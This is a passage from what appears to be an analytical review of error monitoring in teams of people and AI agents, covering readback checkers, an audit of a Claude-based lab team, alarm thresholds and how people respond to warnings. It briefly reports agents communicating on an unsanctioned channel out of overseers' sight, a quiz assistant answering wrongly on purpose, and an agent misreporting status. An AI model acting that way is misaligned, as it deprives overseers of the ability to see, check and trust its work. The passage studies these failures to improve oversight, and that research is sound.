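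For a single action, however, the second score is almost entirely determined by the first. A correct item adds practically nothing to the sum of logarithms, because log(1 + *ε*) is close to zero. A missed item adds its weight times log *ε*. The geometric score is therefore *ε* raised to the power of the missed share of the weight, and that share is one minus the linear score:

geometric score ≈ 10^(−5 × (1 − linear score))

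A linear score of 0.68 converts to a geometric score of 0.025, and 0.92 converts to 0.40, which match the published values apart from rounding. A higher linear score always gives a higher geometric one, so the two scores rank any set of single-action results in the same order. Extra successes still make up for a serious mistake. A model that misses an altitude but gets the callsign right has a geometric score of 0.003, which rises to 0.02 if it also gets a runway right.

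The choice of *ε* makes the penalty severe. If *ε* were 0.001 instead of 0.00001, the altitude mistake would score 0.11 rather than 0.025. According to an appendix, changing *ε* over four orders of magnitude left the reported scores unchanged, but this conflicts with the formula.

The choice between linear and geometric scores can change how models rank when the scores are averaged over several actions. Suppose one model extracts all of a climb but only half of a turn, by weight, while another extracts 80 per cent of each. If both actions count equally, the second model leads on the linear average, by 0.80 to 0.75, but the first leads on the geometric average, by about 0.50 to 0.10. An average of geometric scores is therefore close to the share of actions that a model extracted completely. A user may want such a measure, since a nearly complete instruction can still be dangerous, but the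 share itself would be easier to understand.

Controllers' judgements give the geometric score some support. Five controllers rated each of 200 outputs for how well it preserved the instruction's meaning. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.65 for the geometric score and 0.57 for the linear one. Because the two scores rank single actions identically, this advantage must come from instructions with several actions, which make up 38 per cent of the full test set. The two scores ranked the eight models tested without examples in the same order, except that fifth and sixth place were swapped.

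The same formula weakens the paper's main claim, that ordinary scores overestimate how reliable models are. GPT-5.4 scored 0.74 on a standard measure that weights every item equally and 0.54 on the geometric score. But when the researchers applied the controllers' weights to the standard measure without the geometric step, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.77, and the other seven models' scores also rose. The apparent drop therefore comes from the steep penalty, whose size depends on *ε*. A plainer figure in the same table, that GPT-5.4 extracted every action and every required item in only 44 per cent of instructions, is better evidence of the practical problem.

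### Readback products in 2026

Companies have begun to offer readback checking as part of larger systems. Rohde & Schwarz (2026), a German electronics company, announced in May that it would demonstrate its CERTIUM AI system at Airspace World, a trade show in Lisbon. It developed the system with the German Aerospace Center, which had led HAAWAII.

CERTIUM AI transcribes and interprets radio traffic and enters the results in controllers' radar labels and flight strips, according to Rohde & Schwarz's flyer *Transform voice into operational intelligence* (2026). Readback error detection is one of five applications the flyer lists. The company adapts each installation to the customer, so a control centre could presumably buy the system to save typing without using it to check readbacks.

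Rohde & Schwarz advertises CERTIUM AI more confidently than HAAWAII's results would justify. Its *Tech Talk CERTIUM AI*, a page promoting a video, describes a tool that flags readback errors "the moment they happen". But the flyer, the press release and the product page, *CERTIUM AI*, give no detection rate or false alarm figure from a test or from daily use, and they don't name a control centre that uses the system. The Finnish trade outlet ETN singled out readback checking as especially interesting, but its report contains no error rates either. The company's published material therefore doesn't show whether CERTIUM AI has overcome HAAWAII's false alarms.

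Related products transcribe radio calls but don't check readbacks. AVweb's *ForeFlight to Add AI-Powered ATC Transcriptions* describes a planned feature that would display controllers' transmissions as text on a pilot's iPad. The developers are testing it on recorded radio traffic and have not released accuracy figures. A pilot could use the text to check a half-heard altitude before reading it back, which might prevent some errors instead of catching them afterwards.

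Austria's air navigation service already uses automatic transcription for recordings. Frequentis' *Recording-Lösung der nächsten Generation für mehr Sicherheit im Luftverkehr* (2026) announces a system that transcribes speech from six airport towers and the area control centre in Vienna to speed up the analysis of incidents. HAAWAII's final summary had recommended a similar first step for readback checking.

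## Who makes and who catches errors in working teams of people and agents, 2026

The quiz assistant gave wrong answers on purpose, but an agent can also mislead its team by mistake. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) traced 392 errors through the message record of a team of one scientist and five AI agents doing real laboratory work.

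### The team and its message record

The team worked in New York State at a synchrotron, a facility that produces intense X-ray beams. It mapped thin films of nanoparticles, mainly to find out how tiny rods were packed and which way they pointed. The work took more than 50 active hours over three sessions held weeks apart. The scientist set the goals and could change them during a session, while the agents wrote code, ran the measurements and analysed the data.

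A lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks for four specialist agents. One operated the instrument, one analysed the X-ray images, one chose where to measure next, and one produced live plots and reports. They had different instructions but ran mainly on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. The three sessions produced 4,794 messages, of which the lead sent 67 to 72 per cent and the scientist 16 to 19 per cent.

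Afterwards, an audit program using a newer Claude model searched the messages for corrections, meaning contributions that showed an earlier claim or action to be wrong. It read the messages in two separate passes and kept a correction if both passes found it, or if one did and two of three further checks agreed. It then linked each correction to the message that contained the mistake, the message in which someone first caught it and the message that reported the fix. Each link also needed two of three checks to agree. The senders of these messages counted as the ones who introduced, caught or fixed the error.

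Two OpenAI models then reviewed all 392 chains of messages and accepted 84 and 79 per cent of them. A human rater accepted 18 of 21. A chain failed if any link or name in it was wrong, so the totals are more reliable than any single attribution. The human raters' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, so their check came from inside the project.

### Who introduced and who caught the errors

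The table groups the four specialists together. Percentages are shares of all the errors corrected in a session.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected errors | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Introduced by the lead agent | 53 (61%) | 73 (45%) | 64 (45%) |
| Introduced by a specialist | 24 (28%) | 64 (40%) | 57 (40%) |
| Introduced by the scientist | 5 (6%) | 9 (6%) | 7 (5%) |
| No introducing message found | 5 (6%) | 16 (10%) | 15 (10%) |
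| Caught by the lead agent | 41 (47%) | 66 (41%) | 69 (48%) |
| Caught by a specialist | 29 (33%) | 82 (51%) | 48 (34%) |
| Caught by the scientist | 17 (20%) | 14 (9%) | 26 (18%) |
| Lead's errors that it caught itself | 25 of 53 | 26 of 73 | 37 of 64 |

The lead introduced the most errors largely because it did the most work. In the audit, the lead accounted for 50 to 56 per cent of the team's ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. In each session, the lead had 7 or 8 corrected errors per 100 contributions, while the specialists had 8 to 14.

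At least two participants took part in introducing, catching or fixing 59 to 68 per cent of the errors, and a single participant did all three in only 7 to 13 per cent. About a third or more of the corrections required no change to the code or the experiment, only to a mistaken belief, such as a misread result or a wrong claim about a setting.

The scientist tended to catch errors visible in the plots. In one case the scientist noticed that measurements had drifted towards one type of packing when the goal was to study the other, and the agents then found a bias in how the program chose positions. The scientist also spotted fitted orientations where the data had no valid peak. The scientist's own errors were mostly slips, such as naming the wrong data folder or giving a value off by a factor of ten, and agents caught nearly all of them.

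These errors occurred about once every 12 messages, much more often than wrong readbacks. If each error occurred in a separate message, about 38 per cent of the alarms from a monitor with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent would be false, compared with 85 per cent when one message in a hundred is wrong. If only errors that needed a fix deserved an alarm, the share would rise to about 51 per cent.

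### Lost context in the second session

In the second session, the specialists caught 59 per cent of the lead's errors, compared with 30 and 25 per cent in the other two. Luthra and colleagues suggest that context compaction may explain this. A language model can use only the text that fits in its context window, and when the window fills up, the software replaces older text with a summary. The lead's window held 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the second session and a million in the others. The software compacted it 21 times, compared with once or twice in the others.

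A summary can drop details such as which version of a program is running. The specialists corrected many of the lead's statements about their own programs, which fits this explanation. The lead also caught a smaller share of its own errors in that session, 36 per cent compared with 47 and 58.

It is less clear that compaction made the lead err more often. The lead had between 5.6 and 5.8 corrected errors per 100 messages in every session. Its error rate per million tokens it produced was highest in the second session, at 46, compared with 33 and 29 in the others. The sessions also had different scientific goals, and the specialists took on more of the analysis after the first session. Running the same session with a small and then a large context window would be a much better test.

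### Errors that nobody caught

This audit includes only errors that a member of the team corrected. The lead's 41 to 48 per cent is therefore its share of the catches, not its detection rate. If the third session contained as many uncaught errors as caught ones, the lead caught 24 per cent of all the errors in that session, not 48. HAAWAII's count of readback errors had a similar gap.

The missing errors could also change the ranking of the participants. In this record, an agent will look reliable if its mistakes are hard to notice and careless if others check its claims constantly. Only 47 of the 392 corrections concerned the scientific interpretation of the sample or the calibration of the data. The team may have made few such mistakes, or it may have overlooked many, since interpretation and calibration are harder to check than whether a program is running.

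An independent review could help estimate how many errors a team misses. Suppose the team caught 50 errors in a stretch of the transcript, and an outside expert who read the same stretch without seeing the corrections found 40, of which 20 were also on the team's list. The expert found 20 of the team's 50 errors, or 40 per cent. If the expert is equally good at finding the errors that the team missed, the expert's 40 are 40 per cent of a total of about 100, and the team missed about half. This estimate is too low if the team and the reviewer tend to overlook the same errors, which is likely if the reviewer is another copy of the same model.

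### How an AI member changes the talk

Most methods for scoring team talk were trained on teams of people, and people talk differently when a teammate is an AI agent. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, compared ten teams of three people with 12 teams of two people and an "AI" called Alice. Each team steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality, with one member controlling left and right, one up and down, and one the speed.

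The mixed teams spoke less often (*p* = 0.048) and for less time (*p* = 0.015), and passed through fewer rings. Based on the published statistics, the gaps in talk were about 0.9 and 1.1 standard deviations, which are large but uncertain with so few teams. Part of the gap in frequency came from Alice, who spoke less often than the human speed pilots. The gaps in frequency for the other two roles, taken separately, were not statistically significant.

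Alice was also played by a person, an experimenter with long practice at the task who spoke through a voice changer, whereas the third member of an all-human team was a beginner. A skilled pilot may need less discussion. The researchers also ran the all-human teams first and recruited new people for the mixed ones, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of believing a teammate is an AI from the effects of these other differences.

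A much larger experiment, reported in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026), found more messages. Ju and Aral randomly paired 2,234 people with either a human or an agent built on GPT-4o and had each pair create advertisements for 40 minutes. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had, but about 94 per cent of those with an agent guessed correctly.

| Measure | Effect of an AI partner |
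|---|---|
| Messages sent per person | 56% more |
| Share of messages about the task | 9 percentage points higher |
| Share of social and emotional messages | 11 percentage points lower |
| Share of the writing left to the partner | 58% instead of 50% |

People gave the agent instructions, such as "Can you generate an image with a professional looking person at a desk?" Human partners apologised for delays and discussed which colour to use. A language model sorted the messages into categories, so the exact share in each category depends on how it labelled them.

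A third study, *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), found no significant difference in the number of messages per person. The median was 10 in groups without an AI member, 12 with a supportive one and 11 with a contrarian one. A designer therefore can't correct for an AI member by adding or subtracting a fixed amount of talk.

The connection between talk and results can also differ between human pairs and mixed pairs. In Ju and Aral's human pairs, a 10-percentage-point higher share of task messages was associated with about 0.4 fewer advertisements per person. In mixed pairs, it was associated with practically no difference in the number of advertisements and with slightly better ones. These are correlations, since the researchers did not assign people a way of talking, but a scoring program learns such correlations.

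Other signs of good teamwork may also mislead. Drone teams with more acknowledgements tended to score higher, but *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) found that people rarely endorsed an AI teammate's contributions, while the AI often endorsed theirs. Partners also usually use fewer words once they understand each other. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people who guided a partner through a puzzle that both could see used fewer words over successive trials, but an AI guide in the same position did not.

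None of these experiments tested a monitor, but it is fairly safe to infer that one tuned on human teams would misread some mixed teams, for example by treating curt instructions as a sign of trouble or missing acknowledgements as a lack of agreement. There is one direct example of a misreading, from teams made up only of agents. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an automated judge that compared agents' messages with reference facts. When an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the judge counted the report as a false statement by the reporting agent. A monitor with this fault would penalise the members who catch errors.

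### How ordinary mistakes get past a monitor

**Repeated errors.** Agents that read each other's messages can adopt and repeat the same mistake. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how a single false statement spreads as agents reuse earlier text, until most of them accept it and keep accepting it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) found that an agent with enough evidence to correct a teammate still tended to move towards that teammate's particular wrong answer.

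Agreement among such agents is weak evidence that they are right. Three agents that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time will all be wrong in one case in a thousand if their errors are independent, but in one case in ten if they always make the same errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents with the same underlying model or instructions can have correlated errors, as can a language model that evaluates them. The X-ray agents mostly shared a model but still caught many of each other's mistakes, so their errors were far from completely correlated.

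Early agreement also makes later correction harder. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents who reached premature consensus in a debate went on to ignore a correction in 16.5 per cent of cases, 1.62 times the rate in comparable debates without premature consensus. Monitoring for premature consensus worked poorly. Simple rules caught most failures only by flagging nearly every debate, and a language-model judge did little better than chance.

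**Confident misreports of status.** An agent may report that something works when it has checked only the setting. In the third X-ray session, the scientist wanted measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead confirmed that this was the minimum step. The setting was 0.01 mm, but a fault in the code kept the measurements on a 0.05 mm grid. The scientist saw the wide spacing in a plot, and the specialist that chose the positions corrected the code.

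A monitor that compared the lead's statement with the configuration file would have found that they matched. To catch the error, it would have had to compare the setting with the positions actually measured, just as a monitor at Paris would have needed the true air pressure. The audit has no separate category for such reports, so how often agents make them is unknown. Luthra and colleagues also cite a study of research papers written by advanced agents, in which most contained results that could not be traced to the work logs.

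The X-ray team produced about 6.6 million tokens in sessions that lasted little more than 50 hours in total. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 330 hours to read everything. Some of those tokens may be code or other text that no teammate needed to read, but reading even a fifth of the total would take longer than the sessions did.

Stronger models may add to the volume of text. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), agents built on the strongest of three models wrote 3.4 times as much text to each other as agents built on the weakest, and more communication did not bring better results. People may miss errors because there is so much text, but neither study measured this. The X-ray scientist, who caught many errors by looking at plots, may have partly avoided the problem.

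Even a complete message record leaves out some of what agents pass to each other. During the X-ray measurements, the programs that the agents had set up exchanged positions and results through small text files instead of messages. One program wrote the next position to a file, a second moved the sample and recorded an image, and a third analysed the image and added the result to a log. A wrong number could pass between these programs without appearing in any message. For 36 of the 392 errors, the audit found no message that introduced the error, which suggests that some of them began outside the conversation.

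Agents may also use channels that nobody planned. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. A designer who monitors every approved channel would still need a way to detect new ones, such as checking which files and network addresses the agents use.

People also leave gaps in what they record. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) followed a scientific team whose members gathered around an agent session and discussed the agent's questions. Much of the discussion that led them to agree never entered the prompt or the team's shared files, so no agent or monitor could have used it later.

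### Checkpoints before costly steps

A planned checkpoint, where team members stop to compare their understanding before continuing, can complement a continuous monitor because it produces evidence that members might not otherwise put into words. Socratic had to infer people's plans from their movements, but at a checkpoint team members can ask each other about their plans directly.

The scientific team did this with what it called question loops. An agent asked structured questions one at a time, on topics such as the research goal and the method, and the team settled the answers before any analysis began. Three people gave three different answers to one question. No monitor could have found that disagreement in the earlier messages if none of the three had mentioned it.

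The timing matters because understanding can diverge between checkpoints. Lindley and colleagues also studied a machine-learning team with weekly meetings, whose members often believed they shared an objective but interpreted it slightly differently, and tended not to notice until the next meeting. If a misunderstanding begins at a random time, it lasts three and a half days on average before a weekly meeting, and longer if the meeting doesn't reveal it. Members reported that agents increased the team's output and widened the gap between what the team had produced and what any one person understood. More work may therefore now depend on a misunderstanding by the time someone finds it.

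More frequent meetings would shorten the delay but take up more time. Lindley and colleagues instead propose placing checkpoints at "consequential moments", when the team is about to act on a goal, plan or record that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. Possible signals are an action that is hard to reverse, a handover of responsibility and a commitment to one interpretation. A monitor could check for these signals without deciding whether anyone had made an error. Differences that don't affect the next step could remain, since members with different expertise need not agree on everything.

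The proposal comes from interviews, observations and the researchers' experience with their own shared workspace, and nobody has tested it yet. The studies did not count errors before and after a team introduced checkpoints. The time people spend answering questions is also a drawback.

The evidence required at a checkpoint also matters. If the X-ray team had stopped before the measurements and asked the lead to confirm the minimum step, the lead would have repeated the earlier assurance. Taking a few measurements and checking the distance between them would have exposed the fault.

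## How people respond to a monitor's warnings

Unlike a planned checkpoint, a monitor's warning can interrupt a team at any time, and it may be wrong. A designer therefore has to decide how likely an error must be before the monitor warns the team. The simplest approach is to compare the harm from a needless interruption with the harm from a missed error.

### The threshold for a warning

Let *q* be the probability that a particular message contains an error, given all the monitor's evidence. A warning does harm if there is no error, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*) × *C*false. Silence does harm if there is an error, so its expected cost is *q* × *C*miss. The warning is the cheaper choice if:

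*q* × *C*miss > (1 − *q*) × *C*false

which rearranges to:

*q* > *C*false / (*C*false + *C*miss)

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a needless interruption, the monitor should warn the team whenever the chance of a real error is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. It should therefore give a warning even if that warning is 97 per cent likely to be wrong. By this standard, HAAWAII's readback checker did not give too many false alarms. If one readback in a hundred were wrong, about 11 per cent of its alarms would be right, which is more than five times the threshold. The project wanted only about 10 per cent of alarms to be false, but requiring 90 per cent certainty for every alarm makes sense only if an interruption does nine times as much harm as a miss.

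The rule assumes that a warning always prevents the harm. If people act on only a share *h* of correct warnings, the threshold becomes *C*false / (*C*false + *h* × *C*miss). With the same costs, the threshold rises to about 4 per cent if people act on half of the correct warnings and about 17 per cent if they act on a tenth.

A bigger problem is that *h* may depend on the monitor's record. Each false alarm could make people less likely to act on the next correct warning, and the rule leaves out this effect because it evaluates each warning separately. Socratic's rule for interrupting leaves it out too, because its penalty for each interruption is fixed.

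Two hypothetical monitors each check 10,000 messages, 100 of which contain errors. In the table, a needless interruption counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed error counts as 50.

| | Sensitive monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms | 500 | 80 |
| Total cost if people act on every correct alarm | 750 | 1,080 |
| Total cost if they act on 60% of the sensitive monitor's correct alarms and 95% of the strict monitor's | 2,650 | 1,280 |

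The sensitive monitor flags 15 more errors than the strict one but raises 420 more false alarms. About 3.4 per cent of the extra alarms are correct, which is enough to make it the better choice under the simple rule. But if people act on 95 per cent of the strict monitor's correct alarms, the sensitive monitor is worse once they ignore more than about 11 per cent of its correct alarms. Helmke and colleagues wrote that controllers would most likely start to ignore readback alarms if too many were false. They did not measure this, but psychologists have studied the effect with simpler alarms.

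### Slower responses and extra checking

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two responses to an alarm system. Compliance is the tendency to do what an alarm calls for, and reliance is the tendency to take no action while the system is silent. If people reasoned purely from probabilities, their compliance would depend on how often alarms are right and their reliance on how often silence is right, so false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses only reliance.

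In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, which it did in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help. In the other groups, a voice announced failures, and the students knew in advance whether the voice was reliable and, if not, which kind of mistake it would make.

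| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | none | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | none | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Missed failures | none | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Seconds to report a failure that the aid announced | 0.91 (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

The students with the false-alarm-prone aid took longer to report a failure than those with no aid. They still reported 93 per cent of the failures it announced, so they were not ignoring the alarms. Dixon and colleagues think the students checked the gauge before responding. Even so, the students wrongly agreed with 35 per cent of the false alarms.

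Misses had a different effect. Students whose aid tended to miss failures responded to its rare alarms as quickly as those with the perfect aid. They also found 95 per cent of the failures it missed, but they had to watch the gauge to do so, and their tracking was worse.

The students with the false-alarm-prone aid also tracked poorly while it was silent, even though its silence was always right. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the group with the miss-prone aid and about 100 to 130 for the other two groups, whose printed averages seem to have been swapped. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance because each group had about eight students, but the false-alarm group clearly did worse than the group with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the aid as generally unreliable. The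 extra alarms may also have distracted the students.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an eye-tracking study of simulated drone flights by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, had already suggested the same. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks. The same researchers replicated the main finding in 2007. Another experiment found that misses also made people somewhat less willing to act on alarms. The results are mixed on whether misses weaken compliance, but consistently show that false alarms do.

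Errors are rarer in a working team than in the laboratory, and people learn less about them. Only 44 per cent of the alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid were false, a far smaller share than a typical readback monitor would produce. The students also saw after every trial whether they had been right, so they found out about the aid's misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, 85 per cent of alarms are false. The monitor is almost always right when it raises no alarm, and nobody tells the team when it has missed an error. A team would probably learn to doubt the alarms but still assume that a message is correct when the monitor doesn't flag it.

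Slower responses matter more in some tasks than in others. An extra 1.3 seconds would make little difference to a team discussing a plan, but it would use up most of the 1.5 seconds that *SCOPE*'s timing leaves before an aircraft begins to respond.

### Warnings that accuse someone

A warning that a teammate is misleading the group is harder to act on than a warning about a gauge. People can double-check a gauge without offending anyone, but a false accusation can hurt both the accused and the accuser.

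von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, examined how software changes this reluctance. They collected true and false statements about people's weekend plans and trained a language model to tell them apart. It was right 67 per cent of the time, catching 81 per cent of lies but also flagging 47 per cent of true statements. Then 2,040 people each judged one statement. They earned a bonus for a correct judgement and knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money.

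The judges worked in four groups of 510. One group had no algorithm, one always saw the algorithm's verdict, and one could buy the verdict for five pence. The last group received the same offer, but the verdict turned out to be unavailable. The table converts the published percentages into counts, out of 255 lies and 255 true statements per group.

| | Liars accused | Truthful writers accused | All judgements correct |
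|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 40 | 58 | 46% |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 94 | 61 | 56% |
| Verdict available to buy | 83 | 79 | 51% |
| Algorithm's own verdicts | 206 | 120 | 67% |

Showing everyone the algorithm's verdict more than doubled the number of correct accusations and barely changed the number of false ones. People accepted 87 per cent of its "truth" verdicts but only 40 per cent of its "lie" verdicts. Following the algorithm every time would have made their judgements more accurate, but would also have roughly doubled the number of truthful people accused.

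About a third of the judges who could buy the algorithm's verdict did so. When the verdict was "lie", 85 per cent of the buyers made the accusation. Judges who asked for a verdict but did not get one accused only slightly more often than those who did not ask, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the buyers' high accusation rate was not simply due to suspicious people choosing to buy. von Schenk and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may let people shift some responsibility for an accusation. They also note that a free verdict might attract more users who feel less committed to following it.

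People who never asked for a team monitor's help may therefore dismiss its correct warnings, while people who requested a check may accept false ones. Accepting false warnings would be a severe problem where deception is rare. If one statement in a hundred were a lie, about 98 per cent of this algorithm's accusations would be false. A monitor that counts flags would also accuse many helpful assistants if the task were long enough.

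Telling people how confident a warning is may not solve the first problem. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 373 people each judged ten statements with verdicts from a fictitious lie detector. Some were told that it was 54 per cent accurate and others 89 per cent. People followed the detector more closely when told it was more accurate, but they generally departed further from its more confident verdicts, especially those alleging deception. Their involvement did not improve the detector's performance and sometimes made it worse. The scale, which ran from −50 to 50, could explain some of the departure from confident verdicts, because anyone who prefers answers near the middle will move furthest from the most extreme ones.

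Both experiments used written statements by strangers, so neither tested how people would judge an AI teammate. People might accuse an AI teammate more readily, since it has no reputation or pay to lose, or they might defend one that had helped them for weeks.

### Feedback between tasks

A monitor can avoid interrupting by waiting until the team has finished. In *tAIfa*, Almutairi, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested a language-model coach that commented on how teams communicated but did not look for errors in their decisions. It assessed how evenly people contributed, how promptly they replied, whether they used each other's expertise and whether they stayed on topic.

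The experiment had 54 participants, mostly students, in 18 teams of three. Each team did three tasks in a Slack chat, with ten minutes for each. In each task, the team ranked items by how useful they would be for survival in a situation such as being stranded on a desert island. After each task, ten teams received feedback, with a private message for each member and a longer one for the whole team. The other eight received none.

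| Third task | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Length of discussion | 8.8 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Turns per person | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| Score against experts' ranking | 57% | 46% |

Almutairi and colleagues report that the first two differences are statistically significant and the third is not. However, their test of discussion length has about 49 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on how many independent observations there are. A comparison of 18 teams would have at most 16 degrees of freedom, so the test evidently counted each member separately, although all three members of a team shared one discussion. Recalculating from the published averages and spreads with one value per team gives a *p* value of about 0.1, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

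Members of the feedback teams already took 29 per cent more turns in the first task, before anyone had received feedback, and 32 per cent more in the third. The feedback may therefore explain little of the difference. The paper also says that the feedback teams contributed more evenly, but a higher average number of turns does not show that quieter members caught up.

The study was too small to settle whether the coaching improved decisions. With scores this variable, the difference would have to be about 40 percentage points for 18 teams to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The feedback might be useful, useless or mildly harmful. Participants rated it as fairly helpful, but those who received it reported more effort across the three tasks. One participant estimated that about a fifth of the information was wrong.

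### A devil's advocate

A program can present arguments for the other side and let the group decide, without accusing the group of a mistake. In its simplest form, this approach requires no evidence of an error.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested a devil's advocate built on GPT-3.5 with groups predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a prediction from an AI model that was right 66 per cent of the time overall. The model was right only 48 per cent of the time for Black defendants with few earlier crimes, because the researchers had removed such cases from its training data. The devil's advocate then challenged either this prediction or the group's majority view. One version only asked questions at the start, and another replied to people throughout the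 discussion.

The replying version that challenged the AI made the groups significantly better at following its right predictions and rejecting its wrong ones. The improvement came mainly in cases like those in the training data, not in the cases where the model was weakest. Challenging the majority had no significant effect.

People who worked with the most effective version gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings of any group, although they made the best decisions. Socratic's users also scored higher without rating their teams as more fluent. A designer who adjusted a monitor to please its users could therefore remove the warnings that help them most. But people may stop using a monitor that makes them feel incompetent.

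This experiment comes closer than the others to a mixed team, since people discussed an AI's recommendation while a second AI played devil's advocate. But the second AI objected whether or not the recommendation was wrong, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to a monitor that objects only when it finds evidence of an error.

In a later study, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three made a hiring decision in which each member had some information that the others lacked. A language model read the chat and could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for another candidate if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. To decide when to intervene, it scored the likely benefit of each possible message from 0 to 100 and sent the best one if its score exceeded 70. The researchers based that threshold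 on their scoring guide and pilot conversations, not on estimates of how harmful an interruption or a missed intervention would be.

All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33 per cent) without the program and in 26 of 46 (57 per cent) with it. The program did not know which candidate was best, so it must have helped by changing the discussion. Groups with the program were also more often unanimous, and a group counted as correct only if every member voted for the right candidate. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the third member in groups where the other two had already chosen correctly. The experiment did not separate the effects of the three kinds of message, so the devil's advocate messages may have contributed little to the gain.

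### Who receives the warning and what it contains

Córdova and colleagues also compared private messages with messages to the whole group. In half of the groups that had the program, each member had a personal assistant whose messages the others could not read. In the other half, everyone saw the same messages. In each arrangement, 26 of 46 groups were correct, though with samples this small the true success rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

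People preferred the shared messages, rating them higher on all eight questions, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. One person with a private assistant wished that "the messages were universal info between all participants". However, Córdova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which private prompts to contribute worked better than public ones.

If a monitor sends a warning about an error privately, a false alarm embarrasses nobody and interrupts only one person. But that person has to pass on a correct warning, which the Paris controller failed to do effectively. A shared message gives the whole team the same information and lets someone else correct the error if that person is busy. It also lets everyone see how often the monitor is wrong.

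The best person to warn probably depends on the suspected error. A warning about a mismatched altitude should go to the controller, who can correct it in seconds. A warning about a conflict between two people's plans should go to both of them. Suspicion of an AI teammate should go first to a person who can investigate, through a channel that the AI cannot read, unless the team is about to act on the AI's advice. These suggestions are based on who can act on the warning, as none of the experiments here compared recipients for a warning about an AI member.

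There is a stronger case for showing the evidence behind a warning than for showing only a confidence score. The students who distrusted their alarm lost time rechecking the gauge, so a display that put the instruction and the readback side by side might shorten the check. It would also let people reject a false alarm without losing trust in the next one. A confidence score alone does neither, and in the lie-detection experiment it was associated with more disagreement.

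Evidence takes time to read, however, and a fluent explanation could make a false warning more convincing. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* cites research suggesting that transparent methods make people more willing to accept an AI's decisions, but team members need to accept correct warnings and reject false ones. For an urgent warning, the two conflicting values may be enough, with the full reasoning available afterwards. Testing whether evidence helps would require giving teams the same correct and false warnings with and without it, and counting how many of each they acted on.

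### Whether monitored people speak up less

People may say less if a program analyses every message, particularly if their employer keeps the results. The drone teams that expressed more uncertainty tended to score lower, but a member who knew a program treated uncertainty as a bad sign might stop saying "I'm not sure". The monitor and the other members would then lose useful evidence. People could also move difficult conversations to a channel the monitor doesn't cover. Almutairi and colleagues note that people may also "game" simple measures by changing their behaviour superficially.

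A monitor might also help people speak up. In the hiring experiment, groups that received shared messages from the program revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without it. Groups with private assistants averaged 1.9, which was not significantly higher than 1.7. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said an AI devil's advocate had made disagreement less lonely: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another saw little point in the extra effort if the decision stayed the same.

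Protecting a dissenter's identity is difficult. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared two ways of supporting a low-ranking member who disagreed with the majority. The AI either produced its own counterarguments or let the member privately send it an objection, which it reworded and presented as its own. The AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere, but the relayed objections often left participants feeling less safe and less satisfied. In a small group with one known dissenter, colleagues may easily guess who raised a relayed objection.

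None of these studies measures the effect of surveillance itself. Researchers also recorded and analysed the chats of the groups without an AI, so the comparisons show only the effect of the program's messages. The hiring groups were strangers who met once, and nobody's job depended on the transcript. To test surveillance directly in mixed teams, researchers could tell some members that a monitor was checking only the AI, others that it was checking everyone, and others that managers would see its reports. They could then compare how often people admitted mistakes or challenged the AI.
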